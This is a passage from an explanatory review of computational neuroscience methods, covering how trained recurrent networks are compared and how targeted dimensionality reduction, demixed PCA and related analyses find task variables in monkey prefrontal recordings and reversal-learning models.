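For dynamics, they used *dynamical similarity analysis*. This method records a network's activity, combines each state with the states just before it, and finds the matrix M that best predicts the next combined state from the present one. Including the recent past lets a linear rule approximate nonlinear dynamics. The distance between networks X and Y is then

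min over Q of ‖M_X − Q M_Y Q⁻¹‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. SVCCA asks whether two networks visit corresponding states, and treats each moment separately. Dynamical similarity analysis asks whether their states change by the same rule.

For weights, they calculated

min over P of ‖W_X − Pᵀ W_Y P‖

where W_X and W_Y are the recurrent weights and P can only reorder the units. Two networks that differ only in how someone numbered their units have a distance of zero.

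The linear networks A and B from the previous section, together with a third network, C, show how these measures can disagree. In C, unit 1 stores the total by feeding back to itself with a weight of 1, and unit 2 has no recurrent connections. The matrix that updates a linear network's activity is its weight matrix, so both formulas apply to it directly.

| Pair | Average correlation | Distance between dynamics | Distance between weights |
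|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's weights are less similar to C's than to B's, yet A and C have identical dynamics, because rotating A's activity by 45 degrees gives C's. Canonical correlation, the measure behind SVCCA, is perfect for A and B as well as for A and C, provided that the analysis keeps both directions of B's activity. This is because the running total is a weighted sum of the activities in each network, and A and C carry nothing else when they start from zero. The measure therefore does not detect the oscillation that distinguishes B from the other two.

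Huang and colleagues found the following differences among trained networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

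They made tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels. In the pulse-comparison task, they also tried lengthening the delay and asking for the size of the difference as well as its sign. "Feature learning" is how much training changes a network's internal activity, as opposed to the network reading the answer off its initial random responses. Structural regularisation, in the last row, is an extra penalty during training that pushes the recurrent weights towards a low rank or sets many of them to zero.

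The result for dynamics supports the contravariance principle, and it doesn't seem to be an artefact of noise. When Huang and colleagues split a single network's recordings in half, the distances between the halves were on average about a tenth of those between networks. But their changes to make tasks harder mostly added constraints and opened up few new strategies, so the experiment doesn't rule out Turner and colleagues' other possibility.

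The weights, by contrast, differed more between networks when the task was harder. Huang and colleagues suggest that a harder task forces a network to move further from its random starting point, so networks with different starting points end up further apart. They confirmed that the weights do move further. However, the formula doesn't correct for the overall size of the weights, so part of the increase may arise only because harder tasks need larger weights.

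Networks with more similar dynamics didn't always behave more alike. Stronger feature learning made dynamics more alike on the training trials but made errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with SVCCA, none of the four changes had a consistent effect.

The larger networks resembled one another more than the smaller ones did, even though additional units make more solutions possible. This held when the strength of feature learning was kept equal. In the usual setup, enlarging a network weakens feature learning, which can cancel the effect. So the variety among trained networks depends on which solutions training tends to find, as well as on how many exist.

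### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Ordinary training, which works by small adjustments, has a *simplicity bias* in that it tends to produce networks with small weights and simple dynamics, such as a few fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for solutions that training tends to miss because of this bias. They first trained 40 networks in the usual way on each of three tasks, starting from random weights at four different scales. All the networks learned the solution that earlier studies had reported for their task.

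Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for resembling the first. The penalty increased with how well a weighted sum of the new network's activities could predict the old network's activity. It excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, which any two successful networks must share. If they had instead penalised how well the old network predicts the new one, the new network could have kept the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

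The penalised networks solved the tasks differently from ordinary networks. In pulse memory, one of them had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. It stored them in oscillating activity instead, and its output was slightly less accurate. In context-dependent integration, the line attractors disappeared, and oscillations again stored the total. A linear decoder could read out the context from ordinary networks with high accuracy, but a nonlinear decoder was needed to do as well on the first penalised network. In a third task, the network had to remember an angle. Ordinary networks held it at a fixed position on a ring of stable states, while in a penalised network the direction that encoded the angle kept rotating during the delay.

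Under the conditions used in training, the ordinary networks generally did better than the penalised ones. But one penalised network integrated more accurately when the input was very noisy, and another remembered angles better when the noise was high and the delay long. The topology shared by the networks in the earlier survey comes partly from the way people train networks, so the survey doesn't show that remembering three signs requires eight stable fixed points.

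If several solutions work, some other pressure must determine which one a network learns. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analysed three such pressures in a deliberately simple task. A linear network receives one number and has to output it after a delay τ, and its output at all other times doesn't matter.

If the objective mainly penalizes large weights, the best network for all but short delays has rank-one recurrent weights and holds the number along a single persistent direction, as a line attractor does. Ordinary training also tends to produce this solution. If the objective mainly penalizes activity, the best networks instead resemble a chain, in which a very weak signal passes through many directions in turn, grows at each step, and reaches the output direction when the answer is due. With N units,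 the total activity can't be lower than τ/N, so larger networks can use less activity.

Robustness to noise limits how far this can go. Let x(t) be the activity at time t when the stored number is 1, and let q(t) be the list of how much a small push to each unit at time t would change the final output. In a linear network, the final output is the sum of the products of their entries, q(t)·x(t), whichever moment of the delay one chooses. The output has to be 1, so the two lists can't both be small at the same time. Adding up their squared sizes over time gives

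(total activity) × (total sensitivity to noise) ≥ τ²

Near this limit, a network that halves its activity doubles its sensitivity to noise.

Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. When Qian and Pehlevan increased the penalty on activity relative to the penalty on weights, the stable fixed points disappeared at a certain level, and precisely timed transient activity replaced them. They also trained networks to reproduce a choice signal from the frontal cortex of mice. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity matched the recordings best, so brains may not use the solution that ordinary training tends to produce.

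### What the networks share

Networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task tend to share the states in which they store information and the transitions between those states, at least if the task requires an informative output at every step. If it requires an answer only at the end, the networks tend to fall into a few types. They usually don't share their weights, the geometry of their activity, or the number of directions they use to represent a variable.

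Even a single task can produce both patterns. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. They scored only the frequency of the average activity during training, without constraining individual units directly. Slow rhythms involved many units, while a small group of fast-reacting units dominated the fast rhythms. The units behind the slowest rhythm also formed a separate group in every run. But how networks switched between rhythms varied from run to run. Sometimes a different set of units took over, sometimes the average level of activity shifted, and sometimes the units changed their timing so that one frequency cancelled out in the average. Analysing only one of these networks wouldn't have revealed which findings were due to the task and which were specific to that network.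 This is a good reason to study many networks, as Langdon and Engel did with 200.

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of measure will continue to matter so much. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that it matters little once tasks are hard enough. One of their theorems concerns feedforward networks, in which activity passes through successive layers without feedback. If the activities of two networks match up to a linear map (plus a constant) in two adjacent layers, then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses must match a single unit in the other network, up to scale. This is because a unit whose output is zero below a threshold and increases above it puts a kink in the network's response. A linear map can't move that kink to different inputs, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide. If a layer has 100 units and no network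 of that design could do the task with fewer than 60 such nonlinear units, at least 60 of the units must each match a single unit in the other network. A second theorem extends the match backwards from the last layer to the earlier ones.

Under these conditions, a loose comparison of activities and a strict comparison of units give the same answer. But the theorems are about minimal networks, which have few or no redundant units, and most of the recurrent networks in these surveys are probably far from minimal. The weights of Huang and colleagues' networks became less alike as the tasks got harder, which suggests that the networks were not getting closer to a unit-by-unit match. Anyone who says that two recurrent networks of the kind neuroscientists train have "the same solution" still needs to specify the measure of similarity.

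## How does targeted dimensionality reduction find task variables?

*Targeted dimensionality reduction* locates particular quantities in a network's activity, whereas comparing whole networks only shows how alike they are. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues introduced the method for recordings from monkeys. It uses regression to find one direction in population activity for each *task variable*, a quantity that defines the task or that the task requires, such as the strength of a stimulus or the subject's choice.

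Their two monkeys, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the motion or the more common colour. The dots stayed on for 0.75 seconds, and after a delay the monkey looked at one of two targets to report its choice. The strength of both signals varied from trial to trial, so a monkey that was judging motion also saw colour evidence that it had to ignore. (Context-dependent integration, the task in the surveys of trained networks, is a simplified version of this.)

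Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 "multi-units", which are signals from a few neurons that the electrode could not separate. The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of the units in different sessions, so a point in their activity space combines averages from different days.

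### Why not look at single units or principal components?

Most of these units responded to a mixture of choice, context, motion and colour. Some responded to only one variable, but they didn't form a separate group. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) found the same in four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats. In each set, a clustering algorithm found a single cluster in the neurons' response patterns.

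*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which the activity of the whole population of units varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. But it doesn't use information about what happened on each trial, and the largest variation may have little to do with the task variables. In the four datasets Kobak and colleagues analyzed, 65–90% of the variance that wasn't noise came from changes that were the same in every condition, such as a general rise in firing when a stimulus appeared.

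Principal components can also mix the variables together. Consider three units whose firing rates depend on choice and motion, each of which is +1 or −1:

unit 1 = 10 + 2·choice + 3·motion

unit 2 = 10 + 2·choice

unit 3 = 10 + 1·choice + 3·motion

The first principal component of the activity across the four combinations of choice and motion has weights of about 0.74, 0.22 and 0.63 on the three units and captures 87% of the variance. The position along it is about 2.6·choice + 4.1·motion, so it mixes the two variables and is a poor measure of either.

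### The steps of the method

The first step is a separate regression for each unit at each moment of the trial. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, which follows a similar procedure, writes it as

r(k) = β₀ + β₁·choice(k) + β₂·motion(k) + β₃·colour(k) + β₄·context(k)

with "input 1" and "input 2" in place of motion and colour. Here r(k) is the unit's firing rate on trial k, and the regression finds the coefficients β that fit best over all trials. Mante and colleagues included trials on which the monkey chose wrongly. This helps because on correct trials in the motion context, choice always has the same sign as motion. The regression can tell the two apart only because motion varies in strength, because the monkey makes errors, and because motion is irrelevant in the other context.

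The regression can include variables the experimenter can't see, as long as each trial has a value for them. Kim and colleagues, for example, included the probability of a reversal.

Next, the method collects each variable's coefficients from all the units into a vector. In the three-unit example, the choice vector is (2, 2, 1) and the motion vector is (3, 0, 3). Each vector gives the change in the units' activity when its variable increases by one.

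With real data the vectors are noisy, so Mante and colleagues used principal components as a filter. They computed the first 12 components of the condition-averaged responses and kept only the part of each vector that lies in the space these components span. In symbols, they multiplied each vector by

D = PC₁PC₁ᵀ + PC₂PC₂ᵀ + … + PC₁₂PC₁₂ᵀ

where each PC is a column of weights, one per unit. The filter also removes any real signal outside this space, and nothing in the method fixes the number of components. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, which applied the method to human frontal cortex, used 12 components and repeated the analysis with 2 and 20.

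Each variable still has a different filtered vector for every moment of the trial. For each variable, the method keeps only the longest of these vectors, which gives the variable a single fixed direction.

These directions usually overlap, so the method makes them *orthogonal*, or at right angles to one another. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* does this with a standard matrix factorisation called QR. It keeps the first vector's direction, subtracts from each later vector any part that points along the earlier ones, and scales every vector to length one. The resulting vectors are the axes, and the dot product of the population activity with an axis gives the activity's position along that axis.

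### The order changes the axes

In the three-unit example, the choice and motion vectors are 45 degrees apart. If choice comes first, its axis is (2, 2, 1)/3. The part of the motion vector perpendicular to this axis is (3, 0, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (1, −2, 2), so the motion axis is (1, −2, 2)/3. If motion comes first, its axis is (1, 0, 1)/√2 and the choice axis becomes (1, 4, −1)/√18. The positions after subtracting the baseline of 10 are as follows.

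| Choice, motion | Activity of the three units | Choice first: choice axis, motion axis | Motion first: choice axis, motion axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 15, 12, 14 | 6, 3 | 2.1, 6.4 |
| +1, −1 | 9, 12, 8 | 0, −3 | 2.1, −2.1 |
| −1, +1 | 11, 8, 12 | 0, 3 | −2.1, 2.1 |
| −1, −1 | 5, 8, 6 | −6, −3 | −2.1, −6.4 |

When choice comes first, the position on the choice axis is 3·choice + 3·motion. On the two trials where the choice goes against the motion, that position is zero, so the population appears not to encode the choice even though it does. When motion comes first, the choice axis shows only choice, and the motion axis mixes the two. The last variable's axis always measures that variable alone, because it is at right angles to the vectors of all the others. The first variable's axis is its original vector, so it also picks up any variable whose vector overlaps with it.

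Mante and colleagues kept the choice axis fixed and removed the choice component from the other regression vectors. They tested the effect of this in a recurrent network they had trained on the same kind of task, where they could read the input weights. In the colour context, the regression vector for motion closely matched the network's real motion input. In the motion context, it leaned strongly towards choice, because the evidence the network had accumulated also increases with the strength of the motion. Removing the choice component corrects for this, but it also removes any part of the real input that lies along the choice axis, and this network's inputs did have such a part. The motion axis is therefore not quite the direction of the motion input, and its right angle to the choice axis is a result of the method rather than a finding about the brain.

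The problem was worst for colour in monkey F, whose coefficients for colour and choice correlated at 0.85 across units. Removing the choice component leaves less than a third of the colour vector's squared length. The colour axis explained little of the variance in that monkey's activity.

### Irrelevant evidence stays visible

While the dots were on, population activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also moved away from this axis, by a distance that depended on the strength of the motion or colour, and returned close to it by the time the dots disappeared. The choice, motion and colour axes barely changed direction between contexts. The context axis separated activity in the two contexts.

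Surprisingly, irrelevant evidence produced almost as large a response as relevant evidence. In monkey A, strong motion in the colour context pushed activity further along the motion axis than medium motion did in the motion context. Yet the strong, irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the medium, relevant motion had a large effect.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, in which an earlier stage filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The irrelevant signals were somewhat weaker than the relevant ones, but not by enough to explain the behaviour. Alternatively, the motion input might line up with the choice axis only when motion is relevant, either because the input changes direction or because the choice axis does. But neither direction changed much between contexts. The evidence against these explanations is good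 for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. For colour in monkey F, Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering. (Langdon and Engel later reanalysed the same recordings with latent circuits.)

### How can a network ignore an input that it represents?

Mante and colleagues looked for another explanation in their trained network. It received a motion input, a colour input and a context signal, and it had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. Nothing in its design filtered the irrelevant input. Its activity reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that the motion and colour signals lasted as long as the inputs, whereas in the monkeys they faded earlier.

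With the motion and colour inputs turned off, the network had a line attractor in each context, which ended in two stable points, one for each choice. Activity near a line attractor is simple enough to analyse with a linear approximation. Let h* be a fixed point on the line and δ the small difference between the current activity and h*. Then

dδ/dt = Jδ + b·u(t)

where b is the list of weights from one input to the units and u(t) is the strength of that input. The matrix J describes how a small change in each unit affects how fast every unit's activity changes.

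If the activity moves slightly along the line, it stays there. Let ρ be the direction of the line, so that Jρ = 0. A matrix with such a direction also has a vector σ for which σ·(Jδ) = 0 for every δ. This is the *selection vector*, and we can scale it so that σ·ρ = 1. Taking the dot product of σ with both sides of the equation removes the term with J:

d(σ·δ)/dt = (σ·b)·u(t)

So σ·δ changes only when there is input, and it keeps its value afterwards. Activity in other directions dies away, which leaves the network on the line at the point ρ·(σ·δ). **A brief input pulse of size one therefore moves the network along the line by σ·b.** (In the trained network J comes only close to satisfying Jρ = 0, so the memory is approximate.)

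This is the continuous-time version of the linear integrator from the first section, where w·W = w and w·b = 1. The selection vector σ acts as the readout w, but σ·b depends on the context.

Here is a small example that I have not taken from the trained network's weights. Let x be the position along the line, and let y and z be two other directions of activity, one driven by motion and the other by colour. Without input, they follow

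dx/dt = c·(y − z)

dy/dt = −y

dz/dt = −z

where c is +1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. A motion pulse adds (1, 1, 0) to (x, y, z), and a colour pulse adds (1, 0, 1). The selection vector is (1, 1, −1) in the motion context and (1, −1, 1) in the colour context.

| Context | Pulse | Just after the pulse | After settling | σ·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
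| Motion | Colour | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Colour | Motion | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |

Both inputs initially move x by the same amount in both contexts, and both are visible in y or z while they last. As y or z decays, it pushes x further in the same direction if the input is relevant, and back to its starting value if the input is irrelevant. Mante and colleagues saw the same thing in the trained network, where the part of an input that pointed along the line did not predict how far the network would eventually move.

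This works only if σ and ρ point in different directions. If J were symmetric, they would point in the same direction, and the network could not undo the initial movement.

The context signal rotates the selection vector even though the weights don't change between contexts. If each unit's output is the tanh of its total input, as in the low-rank networks described earlier, then each weight enters J multiplied by the slope of tanh at the sending unit's current state. The context signal moves the units to different parts of the tanh curve, which changes the slopes and therefore J. A linear network has the same J everywhere, so adding a context signal to its input could not rotate its selection vector.

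Mante and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design in other ways. One learned from strong evidence without internal noise, and instead of a line attractor it developed a saddle point, which activity leaves in one of two directions. The other had to produce an "urgency" signal that pushes it towards a decision, and it developed a curve of slowly drifting states instead of a line. In both, how far an input moved the network still depended on the input's overlap with the selection vector. But three networks of one design can't show that this is the only solution, and the penalised networks of Qian and Pehlevan performed context-dependent integration without line attractors.

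The recordings support some parts of this account more directly than others. In the trained network, the regression vector for choice closely matched the direction of the line attractor, so the choice axis from the monkeys is a reasonable estimate of ρ if cortex works in the same way. Targeted dimensionality reduction does not estimate σ, which Mante and colleagues computed from the network's dynamics. The recordings therefore count against some explanations, and the network provides one of several possible alternatives.

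### Separating the variables without an order

Kobak and colleagues developed *demixed principal component analysis* to keep the variables apart while still describing most of the activity. They first split the data X into averages: one part that is the same in all conditions, one that depends on the stimulus, one that depends on the decision, and one that depends on the particular combination of the two. For each part X_φ, they then find two matrices, D and F, that minimise

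‖X_φ − F·D·X‖²

The decoder D turns the activity of all the units into a few numbers, and the encoder F turns these numbers back into a pattern of activity across the units. Standard principal component analysis uses the same directions for both.

Using separate directions for decoding and encoding removes the need to order the variables. In the three-unit example, the decoder (1, 4, −1)/3 reads out 3·choice and is unaffected by motion. The encoder (2, 2, 1)/3 then maps this value to the exact pattern (2, 2, 1)·choice, so the error is zero. Motion gets its own decoder and encoder in the same way.

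Kobak and colleagues tested this on 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. Targeted dimensionality reduction gave two components, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, which together explained 22% of the variance. The first six principal components explained 69%, and demixed components explained almost as much as the same number of principal components. Targeted dimensionality reduction wasn't meant to capture the activity common to all conditions, so this comparison is a little unfair to it. More importantly, each of its components still partly reflected the other variable, and the demixed components separated the two better.

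Across the four datasets, 38 of 277 pairs of encoding axes for different variables were clearly not orthogonal. Forcing the axes to be orthogonal would therefore have done little harm in most cases. The newer method requires discrete variables and data for every combination of their values, and it needed at least about 100 neurons to separate the variables well. It also fails if two variables are encoded along the same directions.

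### One variable can use several directions

A fixed axis can also make a signal seem to disappear. Suppose the motion vector in the three-unit example is (3, 0, 3) early in the trial and (0, 4, 0) later. The two vectors are at right angles and nearly the same length. Targeted dimensionality reduction keeps the longer one, (3, 0, 3), so the position along this axis falls to zero later in the trial even though motion still affects the units almost as much.

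Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the recordings from monkeys A and F with a method that allows for this. Their model of the activity on one trial, with a row for each unit and a column for each moment, is

Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + noise

Each x is the value of one task variable on that trial. The matrix W holds one or more patterns across units for that variable, and S gives each pattern's strength over time. (In their notation, S must be transposed for the sizes to match.) They added patterns one at a time and kept those that improved the model's predictions enough to justify the extra parameters.

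Every variable needed at least two patterns, and at least three in monkey A. Activity for most variables first moved outwards along one direction, then began to rotate into others. The first direction resembled the axis that Mante and colleagues had found. The motion and colour signals faded along that axis, but they lasted in the larger space for the whole period that Aoi and colleagues analysed. The rotation was weaker in monkey F, whose colour signal showed no obvious rotation.

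Mante and colleagues had tested this possibility by estimating new axes for motion, colour and context at each moment. These explained about as much variance as the fixed axes, with about the same time course. I find the later analysis more convincing, because it estimates each pattern from the whole trial at once and checks the projections on trials not used for fitting. But the results may also differ because of details such as the 12-component filter, and Aoi and colleagues note that the number of patterns can change with the number of neurons and trials.

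The rotation began at about the time the monkey's choice could be read from the activity with better than 95% accuracy, 300–350 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Aoi and colleagues suggest that it may mark commitment to a decision or preparation of the eye movement. They say the selection mechanism from 2013 is consistent with the early part of the trial but can't readily explain the rotation.

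A single variable can have several patterns. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes the number of linear dimensions that activity occupies from the number of independent variables needed to describe it. For instance, a ring of states occupies two linear dimensions, but a single angle specifies the activity's position on it.

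### What all these methods assume

All of these methods are linear. The regression methods assume that, at any one moment, a variable adds a fixed pattern multiplied by its value, and demixed components rely on linear decoders. Researchers can capture some nonlinear codes by adding terms to a regression, but it can only find the ones they include terms for. Aoi and colleagues added the absolute strength of motion and colour because some neurons responded more strongly to one direction than to the other, and this improved the fit. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* included expected reward, which is the benefit on offer multiplied by the choice to accept or reject it.

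The researcher also chooses the variables in advance, and the effect of an omitted variable can be included in the axis of another. In the three-unit example, if we use only the trials on which choice and motion agree and regress on choice alone, the choice vector is (5, 2, 4) instead of (2, 2, 1), because it includes the whole effect of motion. Demixed components partly avoid this problem because they include combinations of the listed variables. When Kobak and colleagues studied rats that sorted odours, they listed only the odour and the decision, and the combined component showed whether the rat received a reward. They could not have found a variable that was unrelated to both the odour and the decision.

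Finally, every axis is based on a correlation. Aoi and colleagues say that being able to decode a variable does not imply that it plays a causal role in prefrontal cortex. Activity that these methods discard may also matter. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fitted a model to recordings from mice that had to remember which way to lick. It defined three directions, for the stimulus, the choice and the response, and concluded that activity outside them drives the path to a decision. Similarly, in the small (x, y, z) network above, x changes after the input has stopped, and someone who kept only x could not explain why.

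## What can a behaviour-matching network show about reversal learning?

Kim and colleagues applied targeted dimensionality reduction to their 40 reversal-learning networks and to recordings from two monkeys. They compared the activity along the resulting axes, then pushed the networks' activity along one axis to see how the networks' choices changed.

### The task

On each trial, a monkey fixed its gaze on a central point for 400 to 800 milliseconds, saw an image on either side, and chose one by looking at it. Choosing the better option brought a reward 70% of the time, and choosing the other brought one 30% of the time. In some blocks of trials the better option was a particular image, and in others it was a particular side. Each block had 80 trials, and the two probabilities swapped once, without a signal, at a random trial among the middle 20. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in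 *Neurons of the prefrontal cortex encode a representation of a Bayesian belief*, describe the same task and note that the monkeys had so much training that they expected a reversal but couldn't predict exactly when it would come.

A single unrewarded choice is weak evidence of a reversal, because the better option also goes unrewarded 30% of the time. The monkey has to combine the outcomes of several trials to know when to switch.

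### The ideal observer's calculation

The ideal observer for this task is a Bayesian calculation that takes the two reward probabilities as given and works out when they swapped. Let r be the first trial after the swap. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | outcomes) = P(outcomes | r) · P(r) / P(outcomes)

The term P(outcomes | r) is a product with one factor for each trial. If A is the better option at first, a rewarded choice of A or an unrewarded choice of B contributes 0.7 before the reversal and 0.3 after it. An unrewarded choice of A or a rewarded choice of B contributes 0.3 before and 0.7 after.

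Suppose the reversal is equally likely to come at any of trials 1 to 10, and the subject chooses A four times but gets a reward only the first time. If the reversal came at trial 2, these outcomes have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.240. If the reversal hasn't happened by trial 4, they have a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.019. Doing the same for every possible r and dividing each result by the total gives the first four rows below. On the fifth trial, the subject chooses B and gets no reward.

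| Trial | Choice and outcome | Probability that the reversal has happened | Probability that it happened at trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, reward | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | A, no reward | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | A, no reward | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | A, no reward | 81% | 40% |
| 5 | B, no reward | 70% | 33% |

The failure on trial 5 counts against a reversal, because B should be paying off 70% of the time if the reversal has happened.

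An algorithmic-level description of the ideal observer needs only a running value, S, and the trial number, rather than a memory of every outcome. S starts at 0. After each trial, the observer adds 1 to S and multiplies the result by 7/3 if the outcome favours a reversal or by 3/7 if it doesn't. The odds that the reversal has happened are S divided by the number of possible reversal trials still to come. After trial 4, S is 25.9 and six possible trials remain, so the odds are 4.3 to 1. Adding a fixed amount after each outcome would only approximate this calculation.

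### Training networks to copy the switch

The networks performed a shortened version of the task, with 24 trials per block in training and 36 in testing. On each trial, a cue prompted a choice, and a feedback signal then indicated which option the network had chosen and whether the choice was rewarded.

After a network had run through a block, Kim and colleagues gave all its choices and outcomes to the ideal observer, which returned the most probable reversal trial. They set the target output to stay with the original option until four trials after that reversal and then switch abruptly. Monkeys also switch a few trials late. The delay is reasonable because even an ideal observer's best guess from the outcomes so far tends to settle about four trials after the reversal. Training then adjusted the recurrent and output weights to bring the network's choices closer to the target.

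The trained networks stuck with one option despite occasional failures and then switched abruptly, as the monkeys did. In both, unrewarded choices became more common before the switch, and the delay between the reversal and the switch had a similar distribution. But the researchers never fitted the networks to the monkeys' individual choices, and they expected the abrupt switches because they had trained the networks to produce them. Comparing the networks' activity with the monkeys' is more informative, because training did not force the two to match.

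In the reviews that *eLife* published alongside Kim and colleagues' paper, one reviewer was surprised that the target depended on the whole block, including outcomes after the switch, although a subject can use only past outcomes. The reviewer thought it more natural to train networks to solve the task and then examine the behaviour that emerged. Kim and colleagues agreed, and they cite networks trained on a related task that came to behave like an ideal observer without being trained to copy one.

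### Activity from one trial to the next

The recordings came from eight sessions, with eight electrode arrays in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a median of 706 neurons per session. Kim and colleagues regressed each neuron's activity on reversal probability and six other variables, including choice preference and reward outcome. The axis for reversal probability came first in the order, so it can also reflect other variables. But the association between neural activity and reversal probability doesn't depend on that axis. Bartolo and colleagues had tested prefrontal neurons one at a time and found some whose activity varied with the probability of a reversal.

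In both cortex and the networks, activity along the reversal axis rose over the trials before the subject switched, peaked at the switch and then fell. Kim and colleagues modelled the change from trial k to trial k + 1 as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Rₖ

where x is the position on the reversal axis at a given moment of the trial, and Rₖ takes one value if trial k was rewarded and another if it wasn't. The predictions matched the real activity well, and about equally well at every moment of the trial.

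This fit is weaker evidence of integration than it looks. The researchers estimated Rₖ separately for each trial position relative to the switch, by averaging the changes observed there. Adding up those averages would reproduce the typical rise and fall even if outcomes had no effect. The signs of Rₖ are more convincing, because activity generally rose after an unrewarded choice and fell after a rewarded one, as a running estimate of whether to switch would.

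The exception was the switch trial, after which activity fell whatever the outcome. The reviewer quoted above argued that this is true "essentially by design", because the researchers aligned the trials to the subject's own switch rather than the real reversal. They also found it hard to imagine a system in which this activity would not rise before a switch and fall afterwards. I think the reviewer is right about the average rise and fall, which would appear in almost any system that switches after enough failures, but the argument applies less to what happens within a trial.

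### Where the line attractor fits and where it doesn't

If a network stored its estimate on a line attractor, activity along the reversal axis should stay constant whenever no new evidence arrives. In cortex, it was nearly constant only at the start of a trial, before the images appeared. When they appeared, it rose quickly, then fluctuated and slowly decayed until the reward was due.

Kim and colleagues also measured whether small deviations shrink or grow. In each short interval, they fitted

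z(t + 1) = a · z(t)

where z is the activity's deviation from its average over that interval. Deviations shrink if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. In cortex, a was below 1 well before fixation, close to 1 around fixation, and above 1 when the images appeared. The activity was therefore stable between choices and lost its stability as the monkey chose.

The networks reproduced this only when they were trained to hold their output at zero before choosing. Activity along the reversal axis then became still in that period, as in cortex. The original networks had no fixation period, and their output oscillated between choices. So the part of the trial that looks most like a line attractor depended on a detail of the training task. Kim and colleagues suggest that the design of the task also explains why networks in some earlier, similar studies showed only line-attractor behaviour. Each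 trial in those studies lasted only one or a few time steps, which left little time for other dynamics.

The still and moving phases seem to be linked. A regression model trained to predict the rest of a trial's path on the reversal axis from a short stretch of activity near the start of fixation had a normalised squared error of 0.13 on trials not used for fitting. In 86% of these trials, it did better than a model trained with starting points shuffled between trials. An unrewarded choice raised the whole path on the next trial and a rewarded one lowered it, so different estimates stayed distinct while the activity was moving.

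Kim and colleagues first concluded that these moving paths counted against a line attractor. In the first round of review, a reviewer called this "premature", because fast activity during each trial could be superimposed on a slower line attractor, which might itself be curved. Kim and colleagues revised their account and now propose that points on a line attractor serve as starting states for the movement within each trial. They acknowledge that this also goes beyond the recordings. Their analysis shows that activity is stable at the start of each trial, but it does not show that the starting states of different trials form a line of attracting states.

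Another problem is that, as the reviewers pointed out, activity along the reversal axis affects and depends on activity in other directions. Position on this axis alone may therefore not meet the condition for a valid description. The prediction from early activity suggests that it may roughly meet the condition, but this is not a full test.

### Pushing the networks along the axis

To test whether the reversal axis affects choices, Kim and colleagues gave the networks an extra input for 50 milliseconds while the cue was on. The input pointed along the reversal axis, in the opposite direction, or in a random direction. They applied it on the trial when the network would have switched or on one of the two trials before.

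Pushing the activity down the axis delayed the switch. The effect grew with the strength of the push and was largest on the switch trial. Pushing the activity up the axis on an earlier trial made the network switch sooner. Both effects were significantly stronger than that of a random push. A downward push also increased the activity that encodes choice, as expected if the network is to stay with the original option, but an upward push did not reduce it much.

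A direction can correlate with a variable without influencing the output. These results therefore don't follow necessarily from how Kim and colleagues defined the axis, though one reviewer of their paper said they seem to. The axis may still overlap with the directions that carry choice, and a push along it could act partly through those.

Kim and colleagues studied natural variation in the monkeys' activity along the reversal axis, without manipulating it. On the trial before the switch, blocks with unusually high activity on this axis tended to have unusually low choice activity. Kim and colleagues say that experiments would have to establish whether one causes the other.

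A more recent study does provide causal evidence from monkeys, though from different brain areas. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, scanned four macaques during a similar task. They found activity related to the estimated probability of a reversal in dorsomedial frontal cortex, the thalamus and the hippocampus. When they temporarily disrupted any of these areas with ultrasound, the estimate no longer guided the monkeys' choices, and the monkeys explored options according to how uncertain they were about each one. This is good evidence that these areas contribute, but ultrasound alters a whole area, so it can't show which pattern of activity represents the estimate.

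### What the reviews say about mechanism

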